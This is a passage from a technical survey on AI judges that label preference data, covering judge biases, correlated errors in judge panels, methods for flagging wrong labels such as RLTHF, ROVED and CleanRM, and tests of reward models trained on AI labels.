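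*Aligning with Logic* combines the swap and cycle tests with a third, which reverses the question. A judge that picks A when asked which is better should pick B when asked which is worse. Models that passed the three tests more often also made more reliable decisions.

### Narrow and broad instructions

A judge's verdict can also depend on how much it has to consider at once. In November 2026, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues described this problem in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, a paper from Princeton's Polaris Lab. They gave AI judges a chatbot's reply and asked whether it broke any rules.

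In one case, a parent asks a chatbot whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old. The chatbot answers that it generally is and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this answer broke a rule against giving regulated advice when the prompt contained only that rule, but found no violation when the prompt contained 57 rules, including that one. In almost all of the contradictions, the judge was more lenient when it had more rules to apply. Every model tested became less consistent as the ruleset grew. Prompting the judge to reason in a structured way didn't reliably help, but further training and clearer rules did.

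A contradiction doesn't show which verdict is wrong. If a judge checked 57 rules one at a time, with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm on each, it would flag 44% of harmless replies. The rules may also be ambiguous. *Law-like Principles for Artificial Intelligence* had five models apply a version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude to 5,000 real scenarios. For 20 of the 56 rules, the models disagreed in more than half of the scenarios. When models disagree this often about a rule, rewriting it may help more than replacing the judge.

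These studies are about rule violations in text, but prompts for preference labels often have a similar structure. For VLFeedback, GPT-4V scored helpfulness, faithfulness and ethics in one prompt. A team using such a prompt could ask about faithfulness alone on a sample of pairs and count how often the judge picks a different answer as the more faithful one.

An even narrower check is to ask the judge directly about a detail in the image. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) distinguishes judges that misread the image from judges that read it correctly when asked but still fail to penalise an answer that contradicts it. If GPT-4V had answered "no" to "does the cow have ear tags?", its preference for the longer cattle answer would have contradicted that reply. If it had answered "yes", the check would have found no contradiction.

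A team can also change the criterion and check whether the verdicts change when they should. *VisionQ* (2026) trained a judge to compare the outputs of computer vision methods on a stated criterion. When the researchers reordered the outputs, the trained judge picked the same output on 58% of questions, up from 37% before training. But changing the criterion altered fewer of its answers than before training. Training had made the judge less dependent on position but no better at applying the instructions.

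### Biases that survive a swap

Features other than length can also produce consistent errors. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) describes an "informativeness bias", in which judges favour the more informative answer without properly checking it against the image. Swapping the order of the answers or making them the same length doesn't fix this.

Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs or those of related models, is another example. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual text benchmark, nine of twelve pairings of judge and answer-writing model showed a self-preference of 5 to 11 points. The largest was GPT-5's preference for GPT-4's answers. But GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10 points and marked GPT-4's down by 7, and Llama-3.3-70B slightly disfavoured its own. A shared developer is therefore a reason to test for self-preference but doesn't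 prove it. If the policy and the judge come from the same family, the team should compare the judge's verdicts on that family's outputs with people's verdicts.

### Panels and the Dawid–Skene method

One remedy for a judge's biases is to ask several judges and take the majority verdict. If three judges were each right 80% of the time and made independent errors, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. A larger panel of such judges would do better.

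A panel can also estimate how accurate its members are without any reference labels. For two labellers with independent errors, an earlier formula links their agreement A to their accuracies: 2A − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1). With three judges there are three such equations and three unknown accuracies, so one can solve for all of them. For the first judge,

(2a₁ − 1)² = (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1) / (2A₂₃ − 1)

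If judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of pairs, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, the right side is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. The first judge's accuracy is then 90%, and the same method gives 80% and 70% for the others. (The equations would also fit accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%, so one has to assume that the judges do better than chance.)

The Dawid–Skene method, from a 1979 statistics paper, extends this idea to any number of judges and allows each to make different errors on different labels. It works in rounds:

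1. Guess the correct label of each item, usually by majority vote.
2. Estimate each judge's error rates as if those guesses were right.
3. Update the guesses, giving more weight to judges with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

In the simple two-label case, a judge with accuracy a gets a weight of ln(a / (1 − a)). The 90% judge above would have a weight of 2.20, and the other two would have weights of 1.39 and 0.85, so the two weaker judges together could narrowly outvote it.

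The standard method assumes that, once the correct label is known, judges make mistakes independently of each other. If this is false, the results can be badly wrong. Suppose judges 1 and 2 always pick the longer answer, which is better in 60% of pairs. Judge 3 is right 90% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to length. Judges 1 and 2 always agree with each other, and each agrees with judge 3 on 58% of pairs. The equations then give judges 1 and 2 an accuracy of 100% and judge 3 an accuracy of 58%.

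### Nine judges, two effective votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how far real judges are from independent. The judges were nine models from seven families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Llama 4 models, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. They judged 1,000 items from each of three text datasets. In two datasets, the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In the third, it was to pick the better of two explanations. The reference label for each item was the majority verdict of the hundred people who had labelled it.

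For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated φ, the correlation between their errors. It is 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same items and 0 if their errors are unrelated. With k judges and an average correlation of φ, the effective number of votes is

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The effective number of votes is the number of independent votes whose average would be as noisy as the average of the k correlated ones. On the main dataset the correlation φ was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/φ, about 2.6. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) repeated the test with 32 judges and found between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes.

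Kohli also tested the panel on RewardBench, where judges choose between two text answers, as they do when labelling preference pairs:

| Dataset | Effective votes | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | Best judge | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (main) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 70.7% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 77.6% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 89.5% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
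| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On the main dataset, the panel beat its best member by 0.2 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the others, it did worse than its best member. Dawid–Skene helped slightly on one dataset and made things worse on two.

All nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 of the 1,000 main items, and 90.9% of those verdicts were right. If the judges had been independent, almost none of the unanimous verdicts would have been wrong. Item difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges.

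Choosing one judge from each company didn't help. Claude's errors were more closely correlated with Gemini's than the two OpenAI models' errors were with each other, and a panel with the best judge from each family had only 1.93 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step also reduced the number of effective votes, to 1.94.

### Why judges make the same mistakes

Better models may have more correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they were from different companies.

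This also affects judges that compare a model's answer with their own. They accept wrong answers that match their own mistakes, so they overstate the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company as the judge. The result looks like self-preference, but it can occur even if the judge doesn't favor a familiar style.

Judges with different designs can still share errors. Rao and Callison-Burch compared ordinary language-model judges with Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing anything. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors, three language models made the same error in 96% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% expected if errors were independent. Voting among the judges was never significantly better than using the most accurate one.

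On all seven sets of graded ratings, the judges also agreed with each other more than with the human labels. The human raters may have followed conventions that the judges' instructions left out, so some of the judges' shared "errors" could be reasonable readings of incomplete instructions. An audit that gives human raters and the judge the same instructions avoids this problem.

All of these studies used text. The nearest equivalent for images is Seo's experiment, in which Qwen3-VL-4B and a weaker model, SmolVLM2, chose among the same images. Both judges strongly favoured images in early positions. They chose the same image for 59 of the 300 prompts, and those images were rated lower than random picks. Where the judges disagreed, Qwen3-VL-4B's choices were better than random. Keeping only the labels on which both judges agreed would therefore have kept Qwen3-VL-4B's worse choices.

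Agreement with CLIP, an older and much simpler model that scores how well an image matches a text, was much more useful. This is because CLIP scores one image at a time, so it can't have a position bias, which was Qwen3-VL-4B's main fault. When the two models chose the same image, it was rated 0.10 higher than a random pick. When they chose different images, Qwen's choice was no better than random.

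### Impossible combinations of verdicts

Disagreement between two judges limits their average accuracy, however correlated their errors are. Two judges that disagree on 9 of 25 pairs can't average above 82%, because at most one of them can be right on each of those 9. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) builds a general test on this logic. The user sets a minimum accuracy, and a program checks whether any possible set of correct labels would let both judges reach it. If none would, at least one judge falls short, although the test can't identify which.

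In the paper's example, GPT-4 and a group of researchers each labeled 25 pairs of chatbot answers, marking each pair as a win for the first answer, a win for the second, or a tie. According to the paper, no answer key would let both exceed 50% accuracy on all three kinds of label, but the published counts do allow one. Suppose the first answer was better in the six pairs where either side chose it. GPT-4 called six other pairs ties that the researchers gave to the second answer. Suppose two of those were ties, as were the three pairs that both sides called ties, and the second answer was better in the remaining 14. Both sides would then be at least 60% accurate on every label. The paper's test should not have flagged a problem at the 50% threshold, but its general logic is sound.

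As Corrada-Emmanuel points out, judges that agree never set off the alarm. Two judges that always prefer the longer answer would pass no matter what accuracy was required.

### When a panel is worth using

Kohli's results seem to conflict with a 2024 paper by Verga and colleagues, *Replacing Judges with Juries*, in which panels of smaller models did better than single large judges on six datasets. Kohli explains that Verga and colleagues compared their panels with the average judge, not the best one. The nine judges in Kohli's main test were right 67.5% of the time on average, so the panel beat the average judge by 4.5 points but only matched the best one.

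A team with no reference labels doesn't know which judge is best, and a majority vote protects it from relying on a single poor one. A vote also limits the effect of any one judge's self-preference. But a few hundred pairs with known answers are usually enough to identify a clearly superior judge, and using that judge alone costs less than running nine.

A panel can sometimes be more accurate than any of its members, even when the judges' errors are correlated. *SynthAVE* (2026), which labelled product information for online shops, found this with a panel of 21 judge configurations that amounted to only about 2.6 effective votes. Error correlations averaged 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between families, so adding another family helped more than adding another prompt for the same model. Kohli found that family made much less difference, so a team should measure these correlations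 on its own data, using an audit sample or known-answer pairs.

A team that uses a panel should save each judge's vote as well as the majority verdict. In Kohli's main test, the majority was right on 90.9% of the items where all nine judges agreed, but only 63.1% of the rest. Disagreement between judges can therefore help a team choose which pairs people should check.

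## Sending people to the labels most likely to be wrong

In Kohli's main test, reviewing only the items on which the nine judges disagreed would have caught about 251 of the majority vote's 280 errors, but reviewers would have had to read 681 of the 1,000 items. A useful flag has to pick out a small group of labels that contains a large share of the errors.

Suppose a team flags 1,000 of its 10,000 labels, and 40% of the flagged labels are wrong, compared with 5% of the other 9,000. The flagged group then contains 400 wrong labels and the rest contain 450, so the overall error rate is 8.5%. If reviewers correct every wrong label in the flagged group, 450 errors remain and the rate falls to 4.5%. Reviewing 1,000 labels chosen at random would fix only about 85 errors and leave the rate at about 7.65%.

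The flag makes an hour of review almost five times as productive, but more than half of the errors are in labels that nobody reviews. The example also assumes that reviewers are always right, although flags tend to pick hard pairs, where people make mistakes. If reviewers were right about 86% of the flagged pairs, which is the rough estimate for VLFeedback's annotators, 140 flagged labels would still be wrong and the overall error rate would be 5.9%.

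### Signals that a label may be wrong

The simplest sign that a label may be wrong is low confidence from the judge. Some judges return a probability, and for others a team can use the gap between the two scores or count how often repeated queries give the same verdict. But low-confidence labels are mostly near-ties, where errors do little harm. When GPT-4V overlooked the white-framed clock, it gave the wrong answer full marks, so a team that reviewed only pairs with narrow score gaps would probably have missed the error.

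A team can also train a reward model on the labels and list the pairs where it scores the rejected answer higher. The training loss on each pair shows how strongly the model favors one answer, because the loss is −ln of the probability that the model assigns to the recorded label. A loss of 0.69 means that the model scores the two answers equally, and a higher loss means that it scores the rejected answer higher. At a loss of 3, the model assigns the label a probability of only 5%.

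This works because neural networks tend to learn patterns shared by many examples before they memorise exceptions. Early in training, a wrong label that contradicts the general pattern has a high loss. If training goes on too long, the network memorises that label as well, and the label's loss falls.

If the judge explains its verdicts, a team can also look for explanations that contradict the scores. People found a well-known fault in UltraFeedback this way.

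### The UltraFeedback scoring error

For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 critiqued each answer and gave it an overall score. It also rated each answer separately for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. In 2023 Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling software, sorted the chosen answers by score and found that many at the top were bad. When the team displayed the critiques next to the scores, it found scathing critiques of answers with top marks. It quickly identified hundreds of these cases and later narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples.

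The critiques were right but the scores were wrong, so GPT-4's judgement was probably not at fault. In a November 2023 bug report, *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score*, dvsrepo traced the problem to answers with the lowest score. Most of the affected answers had a recorded score of 10, according to dvilasuero's notes on the model that Argilla later trained. The most likely explanation is that a processing error turned 1s into 10s, which would put some of the worst answers in the dataset at the top of the list.

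A random audit would have contained a few of these errors. One version of UltraFeedback with a single pair per prompt has about 63,600 pairs, according to Hugging Face's *preference datasets for dpo*. When the highest score decides which answer is chosen, a false 10 nearly always wins, so 2,000 affected answers would produce almost 2,000 affected pairs. The expected number in an audit of 200 pairs is

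200 × 2,000 / 63,600 ≈ 6.3

An audit of 200 single answers, drawn from all 256,000, would contain only 1.6 of these errors on average, with a 21% chance of containing none. Even six wrong pairs would be easy to overlook. If annotators disagreed with 24% of the labels, as they did for VLFeedback, the six would be among about 48 disagreements, and only someone who read the critiques could see that they were connected.

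Argilla rebuilt the pairs using the average of the four separate ratings, and the chosen answer changed in about half of them. The bug affected only about 3% of prompts, so most of the changes must have come from the new scoring rule, and they don't show that half of the old labels were wrong. Notus, the chatbot that Argilla trained on the rebuilt pairs, won 91.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a standard chatbot test. Zephyr, trained with the same recipe on the old pairs, won 90.6%. Notus did slightly worse than Zephyr on another test, MT-Bench, so the rebuilt labels made little measurable difference.

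### RLTHF

Argilla's staff found the errors by browsing. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, use a reward model to choose which labels people should check. Their method works in rounds:

1. An AI judge labels every pair, and the researchers train a reward model on the labels.
2. They calculate r(chosen) − r(rejected) for each pair and sort the pairs from the largest gap to the smallest. The resulting curve has two bends, the "elbow" and the "knee". Labels before the elbow are mostly right, and labels after the knee are much less reliable.
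3. At the very bottom, the reward model strongly prefers the rejected answer. The researchers flip these labels without asking anyone, starting where the gap is as far below zero as it is above zero at the elbow.
4. People label pairs from that point on, covering 4% of the data in each round.
5. The researchers train a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on AI labels from the reliable end of the list. Then they return to step 2.

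They ran this on a random quarter of each dataset and used the final reward model to label the rest. People labeled about 9,700 pairs in HH, the dialogue dataset, and about 6,500 in a set of Reddit summaries, which were 6% and 7% of all pairs. On new pairs, the reward model was 89.6% accurate for HH, compared with 74.7% for GPT-4o's own labels, and 88.0% accurate for the summaries, compared with 78.8% for GPT-4o.

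The researchers then trained chatbots on the labels with DPO. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared their answers with those of the same chatbot before DPO:

| Training labels | Win rate, HH | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with random human review | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Random review used the same number of human labels as RLTHF but could correct few errors. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, reviewing a random 6% of the dataset corrects only 1.5% of all labels.

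However, nobody reviewed any pairs for this experiment. The "human" labels came from the existing datasets, but the researchers first trained a reward model on them and flipped every label it disagreed with, which was 25% of HH and 20% of the summaries. Training on the altered labels raised the HH win rate from 51.0% to 55.7%, so the flips probably corrected more labels than they spoiled. But they also removed the human judgements that are hardest for a reward model to predict, so with real reviewers RLTHF would probably need more than 6 or 7% of the labels to do as well.

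Xu and colleagues also tested their method without human labels. They started with labels from a weaker judge, GPT-4o mini, and five rounds on HH raised accuracy only from 75.0% to 75.7%. With human labels, but without repeating them or dropping the less reliable AI labels, accuracy reached 75.8%. The full method, which does both, reached 87.7%. A small number of corrections has little effect if the training treats them like any other label.

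### The two stages behind SynPref-40M

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used human labels to guide AI judges on a much larger dataset. The dataset, SynPref-40M, contains 40 million pairs of text answers collected from public sources. Most of the answers and many of the labels came from AI models.

The first stage covered about a million pairs in eight rounds. People verified some of the pairs, which formed a "gold" set, and AI judges labelled others, which formed a "silver" set. In each round, the researchers trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones. For every gold pair the model got wrong, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the unverified pool. They also retrieved a few for each pair it got right with low confidence, such as three when it gave the correct label a 70% chance. Several AI judges then labelled the retrieved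 pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples.

The second stage used no new human labels. The researchers trained another reward model on only the human-verified pairs. They kept an existing label if this "gold" model agreed with it and so did either the best model from the first stage or the AI judges. This left 26 million pairs. In an experimental version, they also flipped the labels of the discarded pairs and added those pairs back.

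Fewer than 20 annotators worked on the project for about nine months. Liu and colleagues say people verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, but they also report 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week, which comes to about 80,000 to 120,000 over nine months. Even 500,000 pairs would be only 1.25% of the dataset.

To test the second stage, people checked random samples of the labels that it had kept and flipped. They also checked what the same procedure would have done with older reward models:

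| Reward model used as the filter | Agreement with kept labels | Agreement with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Older 8B model | 69% | 57% |
| Older 27B model | 72% | 61% |
| Both older models | 71% | 60% |
| Best model from stage 1 | 78% | 79% |
| Gold model | 84% | 88% |
| Best and gold models together | 86% | 92% |

When an older model flipped a label, people preferred the original about 40% of the time. Using both older models didn't help, which suggests they made many of the same mistakes. The gold model did far better, and its training labels had all passed human review. Still, people disagreed with 14% of the labels the final filter kept. Across 26 million pairs, that would be about 3.6 million disagreements, although some would be matters of taste or reviewers' mistakes.

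Human review helped more when annotators had more guidance and tools. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 points on a set of benchmarks. Adding pairs that people had checked using only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also had written criteria for each pair, and 3.2 points when they had the criteria, a search engine and AI assistants. A team may therefore gain little from sending its hardest pairs to people who have no way to check the facts.

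### ROVED's two thresholds

A robot's policy keeps producing new behaviour during training, so labelling and review have to continue throughout. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for this called ROVED. Its judge is a small model that measures how well each video frame matches a description such as "open the door". It adds up the scores for each clip and labels the clip with the higher total as the better one. This takes less than 0.009 seconds, but the labels are often wrong. The method can send difficult pairs to an "oracle", which is either a person or a much larger vision-language model.

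ROVED sorts the labels by how far they are from the reward model's predictions. The measure is the KL divergence between the label and the prediction, which for a definite label is the same as the training loss. There are two thresholds:

lower = −ln ρ + αρ + βs

upper = 3 ln 10 ≈ 6.9

Here ρ is the highest loss among the labels that passed the filter in the last update, and s is the standard deviation of the divergences. The setting α is 0.5, and β falls from 3 to 1 during training, so the filter is looser at first.

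- **Below the lower threshold**, the method keeps the judge's label. If ρ were 0.1 and s close to zero, the threshold would be about 2.35, so the method would keep any label to which the reward model gave at least a 9.5% chance.
- **Above the upper threshold**, it flips the label automatically. This happens only when the reward model gives the label less than one chance in a thousand.
- **Between the two**, the label is uncertain and may go to the oracle. In each round the judge labels 128 new pairs, and the oracle labels at most 32.

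The oracle's labels train the reward model and the small layers added on top of the judge to improve it. The judge also learns to predict which action the robot took between two frames, so that it adapts as the robot's behaviour changes.

ROVED matched PEBBLE, a standard method that uses only oracle labels, on eight simulated tasks such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. It used 50 to 80% fewer oracle labels, or 75 to 90% fewer when it started with a judge that had already adapted to a related task. In the best case, it needed 2,500 oracle labels where PEBBLE needed 25,000. When the oracle was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which took about five seconds per query, ROVED matched a Gemini-only method with half as many queries.

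Sending random pairs to the oracle gave worse results than sending uncertain ones. When the judge was left unchanged, the robot's success rate rose at first and then fell, because the judge's labels became less and less suited to what the robot was doing.

### How a reward model comes to endorse bad labels

PrefVLM, an earlier version of this method, matched PEBBLE on five robot tasks using 1,000 human labels where PEBBLE used 2,000. In *Preference VLM*, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025) also tried the loss filter without any human feedback to correct the judge, and found no significant improvement. They explain that the reward model had learned from the judge's wrong labels, so filtering by its loss amplified the errors.

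The judge with a length bias, whose labels favour short answers 42% of the time instead of 70%, shows how this can happen. A reward model that used only length would give short answers a 42% chance of winning. Its loss would be 0.87 on every label that favours a short answer and 0.54 on every label that favours a long one. The labels with the higher loss would all be correct, because this judge never wrongly prefers a short answer, and all the wrong labels would be among those with the lower loss.

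If the errors are random, the same filter works well. Take the earlier example in which output A's kind wins 90% of the time and 20% of labels are wrong at random. The reward model still learns to prefer A, so the labels that favour B have the higher loss, and most of those are wrong:

| Judge's errors | High-loss labels that are wrong | Low-loss labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 20% overall | 69% | 3% |
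| Length bias, 28% overall | 0% | 48% |

With the length-biased judge, discarding the high-loss labels would remove every win for a short answer, so the next reward model would learn that long answers always win. Flipping them would have the same effect. A real reward model can use features other than length, so the effect would usually be weaker, but it would still push the next model toward favoring long answers.

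Human labels can break this loop if they influence the reward model enough. In SynPref-40M's first stage, the average benchmark score was 74.2 after eight rounds of filtering with only AI judges and the best reward model. Filtering with human guidance raised the score to 79.0, and adding the flipped pairs raised it to 83.0. Without human guidance, adding the flipped pairs made almost no difference.

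### CleanRM

*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a method that assumes 5% of the labels are known to be correct and uses them to estimate the chance of an error on each of the others. It does not send particular labels to a reviewer, and it works on single answers marked good or bad rather than on preference pairs.

A small network predicts two error rates for each answer. One is μ, the chance that the judge marks it bad if it is really good, and the other is ν, the chance of the opposite mistake. If r is the recorded label, with 1 for good and 0 for bad, the corrected label is

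(r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

This is the earlier correction for random noise, except that each answer has its own error rate. If μ is 0.3 and ν is 0.1, a recorded "good" becomes 1.5 and a recorded "bad" becomes about −0.17. A truly good answer gets 1.5 in 70% of cases and about −0.17 in the other 30%, and the unrounded values average to exactly 1.

To train the network, Pan and colleagues compare the corrected labels with the clean ones using optimal transport, which matches two sets of points so that the total distance between them is as small as possible. Two answers are farther apart if their texts differ or their labels disagree. The network adjusts its error rates to reduce the total distance, so that similar answers end up with similar labels. Pan and colleagues then train the reward model with a loss corrected for those rates.

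The table gives R² on clean test labels. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than predicting the average every time.

| Method | Clean labels? | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Co-teaching | No | 0.006 | 0.407 | 0.685 |
| SelectiveRM | No | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| TrainRef | Yes | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
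| CleanRM | Yes | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Co-teaching filters labels by their loss, without using any clean labels. It helped a little here, whereas PrefVLM's filter failed without human feedback. A likely reason is that most labels in these tests were still right, so the reward models learned roughly the right preferences before any filtering.

Clean labels were not enough on their own. On HelpSteer, several older methods that used them did worse than the best methods that didn't. When CleanRM used one error rate for the whole dataset instead of separate rates, its R² on HelpSteer fell from 0.343 to 0.100.

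The errors in these tests were artificial. Pan and colleagues trained a reward model on clean data and used its predictions to set the probability of flipping each label. Another network can probably learn such a pattern more easily than a real judge's mistakes. Chatbots trained with CleanRM's reward model scored higher on three safety tests than those trained with the other methods, but all the reward models had learned from labels with the same artificial errors.

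### Checking the labels that nobody flagged

In the length example, people who reviewed the high-loss labels would find no errors and might conclude that the dataset was clean. A random sample of 200 of the other labels would contain about 97 errors.

The example with 10,000 labels has a less extreme version of this problem. Reviewers would find that 40% of the flagged labels were wrong whether the error rate in the rest was 5% or 20%, so checking more flagged labels wouldn't show which it was. At 20%, 1,800 wrong labels would remain after the review, compared with 450 at 5%.

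Adding a random sample of 200 unflagged labels increases the review by a fifth. At a 5% error rate, the sample would contain about ten errors, giving a 95% interval of 2.7% to 9.0% for the rate. After correcting the flagged labels, the team could then estimate that between about 2.5% and 8% of the whole dataset was still wrong. To estimate the error rate before the corrections, it would weight each group's error rate by the group's size, as in any stratified audit.

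The ten errors are also worth reading one by one. If the AI wrongly chose the longer answer in seven of them, the team has probably found a bias that its flag misses, and can flag similar pairs for the next round of review.

RLTHF includes a small check of this kind, in which people look at fewer than 0.1% of the pairs to confirm that the judge broadly understands the task. But those pairs come from the top of the list, where the reward model agrees most strongly with the judge, so checking them reveals little about the labels in the middle. Labels that a method flips automatically also need their own random sample. Such a sample showed Liu and colleagues that people rejected about 40% of the older reward models' flips.

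Reviewers should get the flagged and unflagged pairs in one shuffled queue, without the recorded labels. If they know a pair was flagged, they may be too quick to overturn its label.

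## Accuracy of the reward model trained on the labels

Because the labels are meant for training a reward model, a team can also judge them by how accurate that model is. The team trains the model on the AI labels, then measures how often it gives the higher score to the output people preferred, using human-labelled pairs that were not in the training data. This requires no new annotation if a suitable human test set already exists.

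### How a reward model can beat its labels

A reward model can be more or less accurate than the labels it was trained on, so its accuracy is not an estimate of theirs. If a judge reverses 20% of clear-cut verdicts at random, its labels are 80% accurate. But random errors don't change which response is usually preferred, so with enough data a reward model could be right on nearly every new pair. It could also be less accurate than its labels if it is too small to learn the distinctions the judge made.

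Mistakes in the test labels lower the reward model's measured accuracy. If 86% of the labels are correct, which is the rough estimate for VLFeedback's annotators, a perfect reward model would score only 86%. A model that is right 90% of the time would score about 79%, assuming its errors are independent of the label errors.

It is tempting to save money by setting aside some of the AI labels as the test set. The judge with a length bias shows why that fails. Short answers are really better in 70% of its pairs, but its labels favour them in only 42%:

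| Reward model | Accuracy on the judge's labels | Accuracy on correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Always prefers the long answer | 58% | 30% |
| Always prefers the short answer | 42% | 70% |
| Copies the judge exactly | 100% | 72% |

Testing a reward model on the judge's labels measures how well the model imitates the judge. Here, that test ranks the first two models in the wrong order.

### VisionPrefer

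Wu, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Multimodal Large Language Model is a Human-Aligned Annotator for Text-to-Image Generation*, built VisionPrefer, a set of 1.2 million preference choices between generated images. Randomly chosen generators drew four images for each prompt. GPT-4 Vision scored every image on prompt-following, aesthetics, fidelity (whether hands and other shapes look right) and harmlessness, and the average score decided which image in a pair counted as better. The researchers trained a reward model called VP-Score on these choices and tested it on three human-labelled sets:

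| Reward model | Trained on | ImageRewardDB | HPD v2 | Pick-a-Pic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | People's choices in ImageRewardDB | 65.1% | 74.0% | 61.1% | 66.3% |
| PickScore | People's choices in Pick-a-Pic | 62.9% | 79.8% | 70.5% | 70.4% |
| HPS v2 | People's choices in HPD v2 | 65.7% | 83.3% | 67.4% | 71.3% |
| VP-Score | GPT-4 Vision's choices | 66.3% | 79.4% | 67.1% | 70.5% |

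(The average is a harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to low scores.)

VP-Score trails HPS v2 by less than a point, and the whole gap comes from HPD v2, where HPS v2 has an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of data. On the other two sets, where neither model has that advantage, the simple averages are 66.6% for HPS v2 and 66.7% for VP-Score.

VP-Score has the same architecture as ImageReward and beat it on all three sets, including ImageReward's own, but it trained on almost nine times as many labels. By the earlier formula for close pairs, that many extra labels would make up for random errors in a third of VP-Score's labels, even if the human labels had no errors. The result is therefore good evidence that the dataset is useful, but much weaker evidence that GPT-4 Vision's individual labels are as accurate as people's.

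The scores look low partly because people disagree about images. According to figures cited by Wu and colleagues, people agree with each other 65.3% of the time on ImageRewardDB and 78.1% on HPD, about as often as VP-Score agrees with them. If errors are independent and each test label comes from one person, VP-Score is right about 79% of the time on ImageRewardDB and 89% on HPD.

The researchers also compared three judges. GPT-4 Vision agreed with people on roughly 70% of pairs in two of the human-labelled sets, more than Gemini Pro Vision and much more than LLaVA-1.6-34B, an open model. They then had the other two judges label a similar amount of data and trained a reward model on each judge's labels. The judges ranked in the same order by reward model performance as by agreement with people, but the reward model comparison required more than two million extra labels.

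### When better labels don't give a better reward model

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EditScore*, got a different result with edited images. They had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 label the same edits, trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on each set of labels, and tested both labelers and both reward models on pairs ranked by experts. GPT-5 was right on 75.5% of the pairs and GPT-4.1 on 70.5%. The reward models scored 63.8% and 63.7%.

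This check failed to distinguish two sets of labels whose judges differed by five points. With 1,238 test pairs, each reward model's accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 2.7 points, so the test could have missed a small difference between the models. The 7B model may also have been unable to detect the details that GPT-5 judged more accurately.

Trained on the full dataset of GPT-4.1's labels, the 7B model reached 65.9% accuracy, still below GPT-4.1 itself. Averaging the model's scores over four runs raised its accuracy to 72.7%, slightly above GPT-4.1's. But this test counts a tie as an error, so some of that gain could come from breaking ties.

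Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RationalRewards*, provide a comparison with the same model before training. The judge was Qwen3-VL-32B, and the model they trained was the 8B version:

| Model | Text to image, Multimodal RewardBench 2 | Editing, Multimodal RewardBench 2 | Editing, GenAI-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B before training | 59.4% | 61.7% | 50.1% |
| 8B trained on the judge's own verdicts | 57.4% | 65.6% | 62.8% |
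| The 32B judge | 64.1% | 67.3% | 76.3% |
| 8B trained on explanations of human verdicts | 64.2% | 70.3% | 80.1% |

For the last row, Wang and colleagues gave the judge the human verdict and asked it to explain that verdict. They discarded the roughly 28% of explanations from which the judge couldn't recover the verdict. They credit this method for the improvement over the second row, but the human verdicts are at least as likely a cause, since both the method and the verdicts were absent from the second row.

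On the text-to-image test, training on the judge's verdicts lowered the reward model's accuracy by two points, to 57.4%. Someone who saw only the final accuracy might think the labels had raised it seven points above chance.

### A good score with no preference labels

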